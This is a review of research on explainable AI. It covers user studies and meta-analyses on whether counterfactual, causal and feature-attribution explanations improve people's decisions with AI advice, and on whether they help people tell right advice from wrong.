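Wachter and colleagues listed three things an explanation could do for the person affected by a decision: help them understand it, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. An applicant who was refused a loan and wants one next year needs to know the model's threshold for approval, whether or not that threshold is sensible.

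A loan officer deciding whether to accept a model's recommendation needs to know whether the model's cutoff is right for this applicant. A counterfactual such as "The model would have approved the loan if the debt were 10" doesn't show this, because it can be true of a good model or a bad one. It can still help the officer check the file. If the counterfactual shows that the decision depends on the debt, and the recorded debt is wrong, the officer knows that the error matters.

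Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, define one measure for explanations that advise the affected person and another for explanations that help people judge an AI's recommendations. The first is the average benefit across everyone advised, counting zero for anyone who doesn't follow the advice. The second is how well the person and the AI perform together. An explanation could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

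Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparables XAI* that most technical work on counterfactuals has focused on recourse, the steps a person can take to reverse a decision. But in the experiments below, people mostly use counterfactuals to judge cases or to learn how a system behaves.

### Predicting crime and predicting trees

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared five conditions. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw one of these explanations:

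- *Feature importance*, which shows how much each input matters to the model in general.
- *Feature contribution*, which shows how far each input pushed this particular prediction, and so is feature attribution in the sense used here.
- *Nearest neighbours*, which are similar past cases.
- *Counterfactuals*.

In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. Participants judged each of 32 cases before and after seeing the AI's prediction. The model's confidence varied between cases, which let the researchers test whether people noticed its uncertainty. Afterwards, participants answered factual questions about the model and rated their understanding of it.

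Wang and Yin tested whether each format improved understanding, helped people recognise the model's uncertainty and supported appropriate reliance, which they call calibrated trust. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, feature contribution achieved more of them than the other formats, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. This is evidence against the argument that counterfactuals should work well because they resemble how people explain things to each other.

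Wang and Yin chose the two tasks because people tend to know more about one than the other. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending. People can use such knowledge to check an explanation. If a bar chart shows that a defendant's age pushed the prediction strongly towards reoffending, most people have an opinion about whether it should have. Few have an opinion about how strongly a hillside's elevation should count towards a prediction of spruce, so they have trouble telling a bad explanation from a good one.

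Familiarity with the subject is the most plausible explanation for the difference between the tasks, but the experiments can't isolate its effect. Predicting crime also differs from predicting trees in its moral stakes, and people bring prejudices to it as well as knowledge. Familiarity can also increase people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

### Therapists, laypeople and wrong advice

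Professional knowledge also made a large difference in a clinical experiment, *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023). Seven therapists and ten laypeople used an AI to help them judge how well stroke survivors moved. The experiment compared counterfactuals with highlighted features, which show the measurements that mattered most to the AI's output.

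When the AI was wrong, everyone did worse, but counterfactuals limited the damage. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a person finds with the share of their positive judgements that are correct. The drops, in points out of 100, were as follows:

| Participants | Highlighted features | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |
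| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |

Counterfactuals reduced the drop by 4.0 points for laypeople and 5.8 for therapists. Expertise made a bigger difference than the type of explanation. Therapists' drop was smaller than laypeople's by 9.4 points with highlighted features and 11.2 with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals may have helped therapists more because they give an expert something specific to check. For example, if the AI would have changed its score had the patient raised an arm higher, a therapist can look at how high the arm went and consider whether the height should matter.

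The study had only 17 participants, so a few people could account for much of the difference between formats. Lee and Chew also report that counterfactuals took more mental effort, and that the benefits people perceived did not match how useful the AI was to them. Still, the study measured how people perform when the AI gives them a wrong answer, which many comparisons of these formats leave out.

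### House prices and ranges of values

An ordinary counterfactual gives one changed case, such as a house with exactly 92 square metres of living area. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input, such as 88 to 96 square metres, within which the prediction would still change. The range contains more information about the model, and people are less likely to read too much into one exact figure.

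*Improving understanding and trust in AI* compared counterfactuals with feature attributions in a study of 236 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI model that explained about 77% of the variation in prices. Each participant saw either no explanation, SHAP scores (a form of feature attribution), ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered the model's predicted price by €50,000.

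In the first 20 trials, participants saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price. Only the interval group was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations. The effect was small, at about 0.16 of a standard deviation on the study's transformed error scale, compared with 0.12 for ordinary counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and 0.10 for SHAP scores (p = 0.163).

The evidence supports interval counterfactuals over no explanation, but not over the other two types of explanation. The three types did not differ significantly from one another, so the paper's conclusion that intervals are clearly superior is too strong. An effect of 0.16 passed the significance test and one of 0.12 narrowly failed it, but the true effects may well be the same size.

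In each of the next 20 trials, participants saw a house without the AI's prediction and estimated both its true price and the price the AI would give. The groups did equally well at both. The intervals had helped participants while on screen, but participants showed no sign of having learned more about the model from them.

The last 30 trials measured how much participants relied on the AI. For each house, they chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own, and smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. This difference disappeared in the half of the trials where participants saw only seven of the ten facts about the house. In those trials, every group mostly chose the AI's estimate.

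Choosing the AI was often sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But they had to decide before they saw its estimate, so they could not reject a price that looked wrong. The researchers also did not vary the model's accuracy. More reliance here means that participants had more confidence in the AI in general, and they might have been just as confident in a less accurate model.

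Zhang and colleagues used counterfactuals differently, borrowing a method from estate agents, who value a house by comparing it with similar ones. Suppose a similar house sold for $500,000 but is 500 square feet smaller and three miles closer to the city. If an extra 500 square feet adds $10,000 and each extra mile from the city lowers the price by $5,000, the house being valued should be worth $500,000 + $10,000 − $15,000 = $495,000. Fixed rates like these become inaccurate when the houses differ a lot. The researchers' program instead changes the features of the sold house step by step until they match those of the house being valued, and shows how the AI's price changes at each step.

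In their user study, people estimated values more accurately with these step-by-step counterfactuals than with similar houses shown alone, with a fitted straight-line trend, or with fixed-rate adjustments. These counterfactuals are directly relevant to the person's task because they connect a house with a known price to the one the person has to value. A counterfactual that shows how to lower the AI's estimate by €50,000 is less relevant to that task.

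### Counterfactuals compared with "because"

Psychologists have mostly compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which in these experiments are why explanations that name a single factor. Feature attribution scores every input, so the results provide little evidence about it, but they do show what people learn from counterfactuals.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people with a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five facts: the number of drinks, the length of the drinking session, body weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. Participants first judged 40 people and, after each judgement, saw the app's answer with one of three messages:

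- *Counterfactual:* With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit.
- *Causal:* John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- *Control:* John is over the limit.

They then judged 40 new people without seeing any answers or messages. The accuracy figures below cover both parts, and the two questionnaire scores can range from 8 to 40.

| Message | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
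|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over the control messages, or about four more correct predictions out of 80. Causal explanations did not differ significantly from counterfactuals or the control messages. Since half the people were over the limit, guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so nobody learned the app's behaviour very well.

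The two groups' accuracy differed by only 2.2 points, but their ratings seemed to differ much more. People were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations and trusted the app more. Causal explanations had lower average ratings than the control messages, though that difference could be due to chance.

The counterfactual explanation also contained more information than the causal one. It shows that the limit for someone like John is between 3 and 4 drinks, while the causal explanation doesn't show whether 3 would also have been too many. Warren and colleagues suggest that people rated the causal explanations low because they added nothing new. If so, a why explanation that stated the threshold might have done just as well.

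### Yes-or-no facts are easier to learn

The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation in this experiment. Participants were more accurate on questions about categorical features (gender and whether the stomach was full or empty) than on questions about continuous ones (weight and drinking time). They improved between the first and second parts only on the categorical features. A likely reason is that gender and stomach each had two values, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60.

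Warren and colleagues recommend using categorical features in counterfactuals when there is a choice. An applicant may find it easier to understand that their credit rating must go from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. But most programs convert categories to numbers and treat every input alike.

But people improved on categorical features whichever message they saw, including the control. The experiment therefore shows that these features are easier to learn about, not that counterfactuals about them work especially well. A feature can also be easy to learn about but not useful. Participants did best on gender, which the drinker could not change to get under the limit.

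### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

Celar and Byrne (2023) reported four further experiments in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. They kept the alcohol app and added an unfamiliar task, in which an app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Participants rated the explanations for 16 cases and then judged 16 new cases without explanations.

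The researchers based their predictions on a theory of how people understand causal and counterfactual sentences. According to the theory, people who hear "she was under the limit because she had eaten" at first imagine one situation, in which she ate and was under the limit. People who hear "she would have been over the limit if she had not eaten" imagine both that situation and its opposite. Counterfactuals should therefore give people more to reason with but take more effort to process.

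In the first experiment, 177 people predicted what the app would decide. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no more accurately with them. In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions about the new cases, and those who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate. This difference is another reason not to use how well people predict an AI's decisions as a measure of how well they make their own.

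Neither result shows that the explanations work better than advice alone, because Celar and Byrne did not include a group without explanations. Participants in the second experiment also made their decisions after the app's help had ended, so the gain reflects what they learned from earlier cases. It does not show whether they would make better decisions about accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

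When the app was correct, people found explanations more helpful and judged more accurately in the familiar domain, alcohol. Both results reversed in the last two experiments, where the app's decisions and explanations were wrong. The lower ratings suggest that people knew enough about alcohol to notice that the explanations made no sense. They would also have found a faulty app harder to predict, because they would have expected sensible answers.

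### Which explanations do people like?

Some studies measure only which explanations people prefer. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people scenes from automated homes and offices in which a device did something confusing. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

Neither type of explanation did better overall. People rated the language of causal explanations as much clearer (4.24 against 2.94 out of 5) but rated the content of the two about equally (3.53 for causal and 3.65 for counterfactual). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they could act on the suggestion. For example, a person in a dark room may learn from a counterfactual how to turn on the light. This fits the purpose Wachter and colleagues had in mind for counterfactuals.

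Developers of programs that generate counterfactuals often skip user studies and rely on technical measures. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether seven such measures match what people think of the explanations. The measures included the number of inputs changed, the total size of the change and the distance to real cases in the data. The first two are close to what a program minimises when it searches for a counterfactual.

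The researchers had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one of seven measures correlated significantly with the combined rating. That measure compares how close the changed case is to real cases with the new outcome and to real cases with any other outcome. Its correlation with the combined rating was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

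Some measures did correlate with ratings within a single dataset, but not consistently. Liedeker and colleagues concluded that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom data but more comprehensive explanations in the obesity data. They found no significant correlations in the heart disease data. They also tried all 127 possible combinations of the measures, and on average the resulting models predicted ratings less accurately than always guessing the mean.

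The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships between the measures and users' ratings. Its results still cast doubt on using the measures instead of asking users, since a good substitute would have to match their ratings closely. The study did not test whether the measures predict users' performance, because no participant had to change their own situation or decide whether to accept the AI's advice. A counterfactual that people rate as merely adequate might still help them do either.

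## Are decisions more accurate with an explanation than with the AI's advice alone?

On average, explanations make people's decisions only slightly more accurate. Haag pooled the relevant experiments in 2026 and found that people who saw an AI's advice with an explanation made roughly one more correct decision in a hundred than people who saw the advice alone. The gain looks much larger when researchers compare people who get explained advice with people who get no help from an AI.

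### Why the comparison group matters

People who get an explanation usually get a recommendation with it. If the AI is better at the task than they are, the recommendation alone will raise their accuracy, and a study without an advice-only group can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. In the food experiment by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, people who got advice with an explanation scored 28 points higher than people without an AI, but the advice alone accounted for 22 of those points.

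Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people who worked without an AI, people who saw its prediction, and people who saw its prediction with an explanation. They recruited 300 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half predicted from census records whether someone had a high income, and the other half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each task had 50 people in each condition. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

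The explanations were *anchors*, a kind of why explanation. An anchor is a short rule that is enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the other inputs are. For the invented lender described earlier, one anchor would be "If income is at most 40 and debt is at least 20, the model recommends refusal." The rule holds no matter how many payments the applicant has missed.

Participants judged 50 cases after 10 practice ones and found out after each decision whether they had been right. On the income task, both groups with an AI were more accurate than the group without one, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. People without the AI were right 63.7% of the time on that task, and copying every prediction would have raised that to only about 69%, so there was little room for the advice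 to help.

Alufaisan and colleagues noted that without the prediction-only group, they could have made the "reasonable but flawed inference" that explanations improve decisions. They also found no evidence that explanations made people more confident than the prediction alone did.

Few people did better than the AI. On the income task, one person with explanations beat it, and nobody with the prediction alone did. On the reoffending task, three people with explanations beat it, compared with ten who saw only the prediction. These numbers are too small to show that explanations did harm, but they give no sign of a benefit. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations written by a language model. About as many people beat the AI with a neutral explanation as with the prediction alone, and fewer beat it with the two kinds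 of explanation that the researchers designed to vary in persuasiveness.

### What the pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Haag included 27 articles reporting 33 studies. In every study, participants chose between set options, and each condition had different participants. Haag excluded studies that used proxy tasks or showed explanations only after the decision.

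The studies used different tasks, so Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) ÷ spread of individual scores

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. Two earlier meta-analyses also used the SMD: *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and a first version of Haag's own work, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024). The table gives the SMD for explained advice, with 95% confidence intervals.

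| Meta-analysis | Articles | Compared with no AI | Compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, close to the 10.9 points in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, an SMD of 0.52 means a gain of 5.2 percentage points. An SMD of 0.09 means a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.6 points.

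If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with explanations would be more accurate about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

The 0.09 and the 0.52 come from different sets of studies, so we can't conclude that explanations account for 0.09 of the 0.52. The comparison with unaided people involved about 4,589 participants, and the comparison with advice alone involved 7,706.

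The earlier meta-analyses did not find a statistically significant gain over advice alone, while the 2026 one did (p = 0.02). The results are consistent because the estimates are almost identical. The 2026 analysis included more studies, which narrowed its confidence interval enough to exclude zero.

The agreement is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the meta-analyses share many experiments. They differ in how they treat one common feature, a display of how confident the AI is in its prediction. Schemmer and colleagues counted this as a form of explanation, while Haag allowed it in the advice-only condition.

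A single experiment is unlikely to detect an effect this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.09, a study would need more than 1,900 people in each of its two groups. Alufaisan and colleagues argued that low statistical power did not explain their result, but they had planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could not have ruled out a gain of one percentage point.

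In the November 2026 experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations also produced a small gain, raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% interval 0% to 33%). With that increase, someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time.

### Why studies disagree

If every study were measuring the same effect, their results would still vary by chance. Heterogeneity is variation beyond that. Meta-analysts measure it with a statistic called Q, which adds up how far the individual results lie from the pooled average and gives precise results more weight. If only chance were at work, Q would on average be one less than the number of results. The 2026 analysis had 68 comparisons with advice alone, so Q should have been about 67, but it was 133.48. A second statistic, I², expresses the excess as a share of the total:

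I² = (133.48 − 67) ÷ 133.48 ≈ 50%

About half of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies, such as their tasks, participants and explanations. For comparisons with unaided people, the share was 86% (I²), probably partly because some AIs were much better than the people they advised and others only slightly better.

Haag found that five unusual results caused most of the heterogeneity in the comparison with advice alone. Without them, I² fell to 15% and the pooled effect was 0.10, almost unchanged. Most of the experiments are compatible with a similar, small effect. However, removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and those five may include cases where explanations did help or harm.

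A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect. Someone designing a new system also needs a prediction interval, which describes how far the effect in their own setting might be from that average. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74 for the comparison with advice alone. With a spread of 10 points, explanations in a new setting could lower accuracy by about 6 points or raise it by about 7. The range is wide partly because they had only 11 comparisons.

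Overall accuracy can also hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice within a study.

### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag used a standard checklist for randomised trials to rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in the study distorted its result. The checklist covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they excluded anyone afterwards, whether data were missing, how they measured the outcome and whether they reported results selectively. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The most common problem was too little information about how researchers had assigned people to groups.

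An invented example shows how such a flaw can produce an apparent gain. Suppose two groups of 100 people both average 70% correct, so the explanations have no effect. The researchers then exclude 15 people from the explanation group because they failed a question about the explanations. Those 15 were careless and averaged 55%, so the remaining 85 average 72.6%, and the explanations appear to have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. The advice-only group never faced the question, so its careless participants stay in and lower its average.

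The pooled effect of adding an explanation to the AI's advice was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. The differences between the three categories were statistically significant (p = 0.02). The 0.11 figure is the least certain, because its printed interval includes zero while its p-value indicates a significant effect. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

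This is good reason to suspect that 0.09 is slightly too high, but it does not prove that bias caused the larger gains. The high-risk category contains only four studies, which supplied nine of the 68 comparisons, and they may also have differed from the others in their tasks or explanations. The pattern did not appear in the comparison with unaided people, where low-risk studies had a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37).

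Removing the high-risk studies also makes the result statistically non-significant, but it lowers the estimate by only 0.02, or a fifth of a percentage point if scores have a spread of 10 points. With or without those studies, the interval reaches no higher than 0.16, so the data do not fit well with a large average benefit.

### Do some formats work better than others?

Haag also pooled the results separately for three explanation formats. The table shows each format's effect compared with advice alone, in the 2024 and 2026 versions of the meta-analysis.

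| Format | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Example-based | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

In the 2026 version, only feature attribution had a statistically significant effect, but that alone doesn't show that the formats differ in effectiveness. Haag's test for differences between them found no significant difference (p = 0.49). The interval for feature attribution is much narrower than the others, so a modest effect was enough to exclude zero. The true effect of counterfactuals could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.21, and the top of that range is above the estimate for feature attribution.

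The results don't show that the formats are equally good either. The estimate for feature attribution is 0.13 higher than the estimate for counterfactuals, and a rough calculation from their intervals gives a 95% interval for that difference of about −0.12 to 0.38. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, feature attribution could be anywhere from about 1 point worse than counterfactuals to nearly 4 points better. A difference of 4 points would matter to a bank or a hospital.

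The order of the formats also changed between the two versions. In 2024, feature attribution had the lowest estimate and the other two were almost tied. In 2026, with 13 more articles, feature attribution had the highest. The ranking is not stable, because it depends heavily on which studies are available.

Part of the change may come from how Haag sorted the explanations. In the 2026 version of the meta-analysis, Haag counts Alufaisan and colleagues' anchors as counterfactuals, although anchors describe what keeps a prediction the same. Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment had the most negative effect of explanations in Schemmer and colleagues' sample. The 2024 version doesn't cite that experiment, so adding it may have helped lower the counterfactual estimate. The feature attribution group is also mixed, since it includes explanations of which inputs matter to a model in general.

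Most of these comparisons are also between different experiments. If researchers tended to test counterfactuals on harder tasks or with less accurate AIs, counterfactuals would look less helpful than they are. Randomly assigning people to different formats on the same task avoids this problem, but detecting differences of one or two points requires large samples.

### Does the format need to fit the task?

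Haag suggests that the format matters less than how well it fits the task. The idea comes from cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 after reviewing research on graphs and tables. A table is better for looking up an exact figure, and a graph is better for seeing a trend. When the format doesn't suit the task, people have to convert the information into a more useful form, which takes effort and leads to mistakes.

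By this reasoning, a counterfactual might suit someone exploring how a model behaves but slow down someone who has to sort applications quickly. Haag cites Lukas-Valentin Herm's 2023 experiment on medical images, in which why and why-not explanations took less mental effort and led to better performance than counterfactuals or overviews of the whole model. Haag also cites 2023 work by Kuhl and colleagues as a sign that counterfactuals can support exploration and learning.

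The hypothesis is plausible, but the meta-analysis does not test it, because Haag rated none of the studies on how well the explanation fitted the task. Without such a rating, the theory can account for almost any result. Herm's experiment suggests that why explanations suit classification tasks, but Haag also cites a 2020 study by Carton and colleagues in which why explanations helped people classify online comments little or not at all. A supporter of the theory could say that the fit was good in Herm's experiment and poor in Carton's, but only after seeing the results.

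To test the theory properly, researchers would predict which of two formats suits which of two tasks, then try both formats on both tasks to see whether each did better on the task it was supposed to suit. Wang and Yin structured their experiments on reoffending and forests similarly, but chose the tasks based on how much people knew about them. Alufaisan and colleagues also suspected that familiarity matters. They noted that two earlier studies that found a benefit used hotel reviews and pictures of food, which people can judge more intuitively than rows of census data.

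Heterogeneity was low without the five unusual results, which is some evidence that the fit between task and explanation format does not have a large effect. The experiments covered many tasks and formats, presumably including good and bad matches, so the effects should have varied widely if fit made a big difference.

### Compared with the better of person and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size of 0.64. The paper also made a more demanding comparison, with either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. People with an AI did worse than that by 0.23, so on average they did not achieve complementary performance.

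Showing an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention. Their evidence on this point is less direct than Haag's because they compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and these may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AIs. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, who did the same task with the same AI.

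It did matter whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following its advice. When identifying birds in pictures, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, in which case an explanation may not make up for a lack of knowledge of the subject.

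The same researchers updated this work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

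That finding does not show that explanations improve on advice alone, because the comparison group had no AI. The systems that gave explanations may have been better at the tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested, which makes chance findings more likely.

Other ways of combining people and AI may be more effective than giving people AI advice with explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed 16 experimental conditions in which 1,423 people received such advice. A method that combined independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse only on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51.1% of the time.

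### Explanations with and without feedback

The gains may be small partly because participants rarely find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants were told the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, participants can learn which kinds of explanation tend to come with wrong advice.

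When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (a difference of −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimated difference was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so it is unclear whether they did better together than either did alone. That estimate rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

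Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. The comparison also doesn't measure what explanations add to advice when people get feedback, which would require giving feedback to two groups and explanations to only one. Alufaisan and colleagues did this and found no significant difference, although with 50 people per group on each task they could easily have missed a small one.

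## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

In most experiments, explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad. They usually made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In the clearest exceptions, the explanations gave people information they lacked, such as the true outcomes of similar past cases.

### When copying the AI was the best strategy

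Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked back at eight studies that had reported better performance with explained advice. In all eight, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, and also more accurate than people and AI together. These are five of the results, including the food experiment by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
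|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (another study) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The AIs in these studies were much more accurate than their users, so users could raise their accuracy just by agreeing more often. A gain therefore can't show that people learned to tell good advice from bad.

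### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that participants would not benefit from simply copying it. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, while people in pilot studies scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT.

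On the review tasks, participants earned a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90%, or a dollar for scoring above 95%, which they could not reach by copying the AI. They also found out after each case whether they had been right. One group worked alone, and the others saw the AI's recommendation in one of these forms:

- *Confidence only:* the recommendation and the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right.
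- *Reasons for the top answer:* the same, plus reasons for the recommended answer. For reviews, these were highlighted words chosen by LIME, a method of feature attribution. For the LSAT, they were short written arguments.
- *Reasons for the top two answers:* reasons for the recommended answer and for the runner-up. On a review, the words that sounded positive and those that sounded negative had different colours.
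- *Adaptive:* reasons for the top answer when the AI was confident, and for the top two when it was not.

The third format is contrastive because it shows the alternative answer next to the AI's answer. However, it gives reasons for each answer and leaves the reader to work out the difference. To test whether better explanations would help more, the researchers showed another group on the review tasks adaptive explanations with phrases that one of them had picked by hand. They also prepared all the LSAT arguments themselves, because they found no program that could write reasonable ones.

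Each condition had about 100 people. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw reasons for its top answer scored 88%. On all three tasks, every group with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but no kind of explanation, including the hand-picked phrases, was significantly better than the confidence score alone.

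This null result is more informative than many because the experiment could have missed only a tiny benefit. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads puts the effect of top-answer reasons on beer reviews between a loss of 2.4 percentage points and a gain of 0.6. The test was also demanding because the comparison group had the confidence score as well as the recommendation.

Participants still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

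### Right advice and wrong advice

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in the average. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw reasons for its top answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easy to see, because most people working alone got the same reviews right. Participants may have noticed the obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less, despite its persuasive reasons. Consistent with this, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI on book reviews, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT.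 One participant said they stopped following the AI's advice after it led them to two wrong answers.

The exception is weak evidence that explanations expose mistakes. Only eight of the 50 book reviews came with wrong recommendations, and 5% of those is less than half a review per person. The proposed reason also doesn't explain why the confidence-only group benefited less from seeing the same obvious errors. Bansal and colleagues say other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

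### Why reasons for both answers did not help

Showing the case for each answer made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low. This sounds useful, since most of its mistakes were in that group. But accuracy did not improve, and the numbers behind the adaptive explanations show why it is hard to gain from doubt alone. The researchers split each set of reviews at the AI's median confidence, which was about 89%:

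| AI's confidence | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Higher half | 24 | 1 |
| Lower half | 18 | 7 |

Even in the lower half, the AI was right more than twice as often as it was wrong. If seeing reasons for both answers led someone to reject five more of those recommendations at random, they would on average avoid 1.4 mistakes but lose 3.6 right answers. Rejecting more recommendations would help only if they could tell which ones were likely to be wrong.

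On the LSAT, people who rejected a wrong answer still had to choose among three others. Bansal and colleagues think reasons for both answers may have made people suspicious of the AI without helping them solve the problem themselves. When the AI was confident, the adaptive version showed only reasons for its answer, so the mistakes that were hardest to suspect came with no counterargument.

### Confidence scores as a rival to explanations

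A confidence score is useful because it varies with the quality of the advice. In the table above, the AI was right on 96% of the reviews in the higher-confidence half and 72% of those in the lower-confidence half. A participant who accepted every recommendation in the higher half and ignored the AI in the lower half would get 24 of 25 right in the higher half. If they matched the 82% accuracy of people working alone on beer reviews, they would get about 20.5 of 25 right in the lower half, for a total of 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. The confidence-only group also scored 89%.

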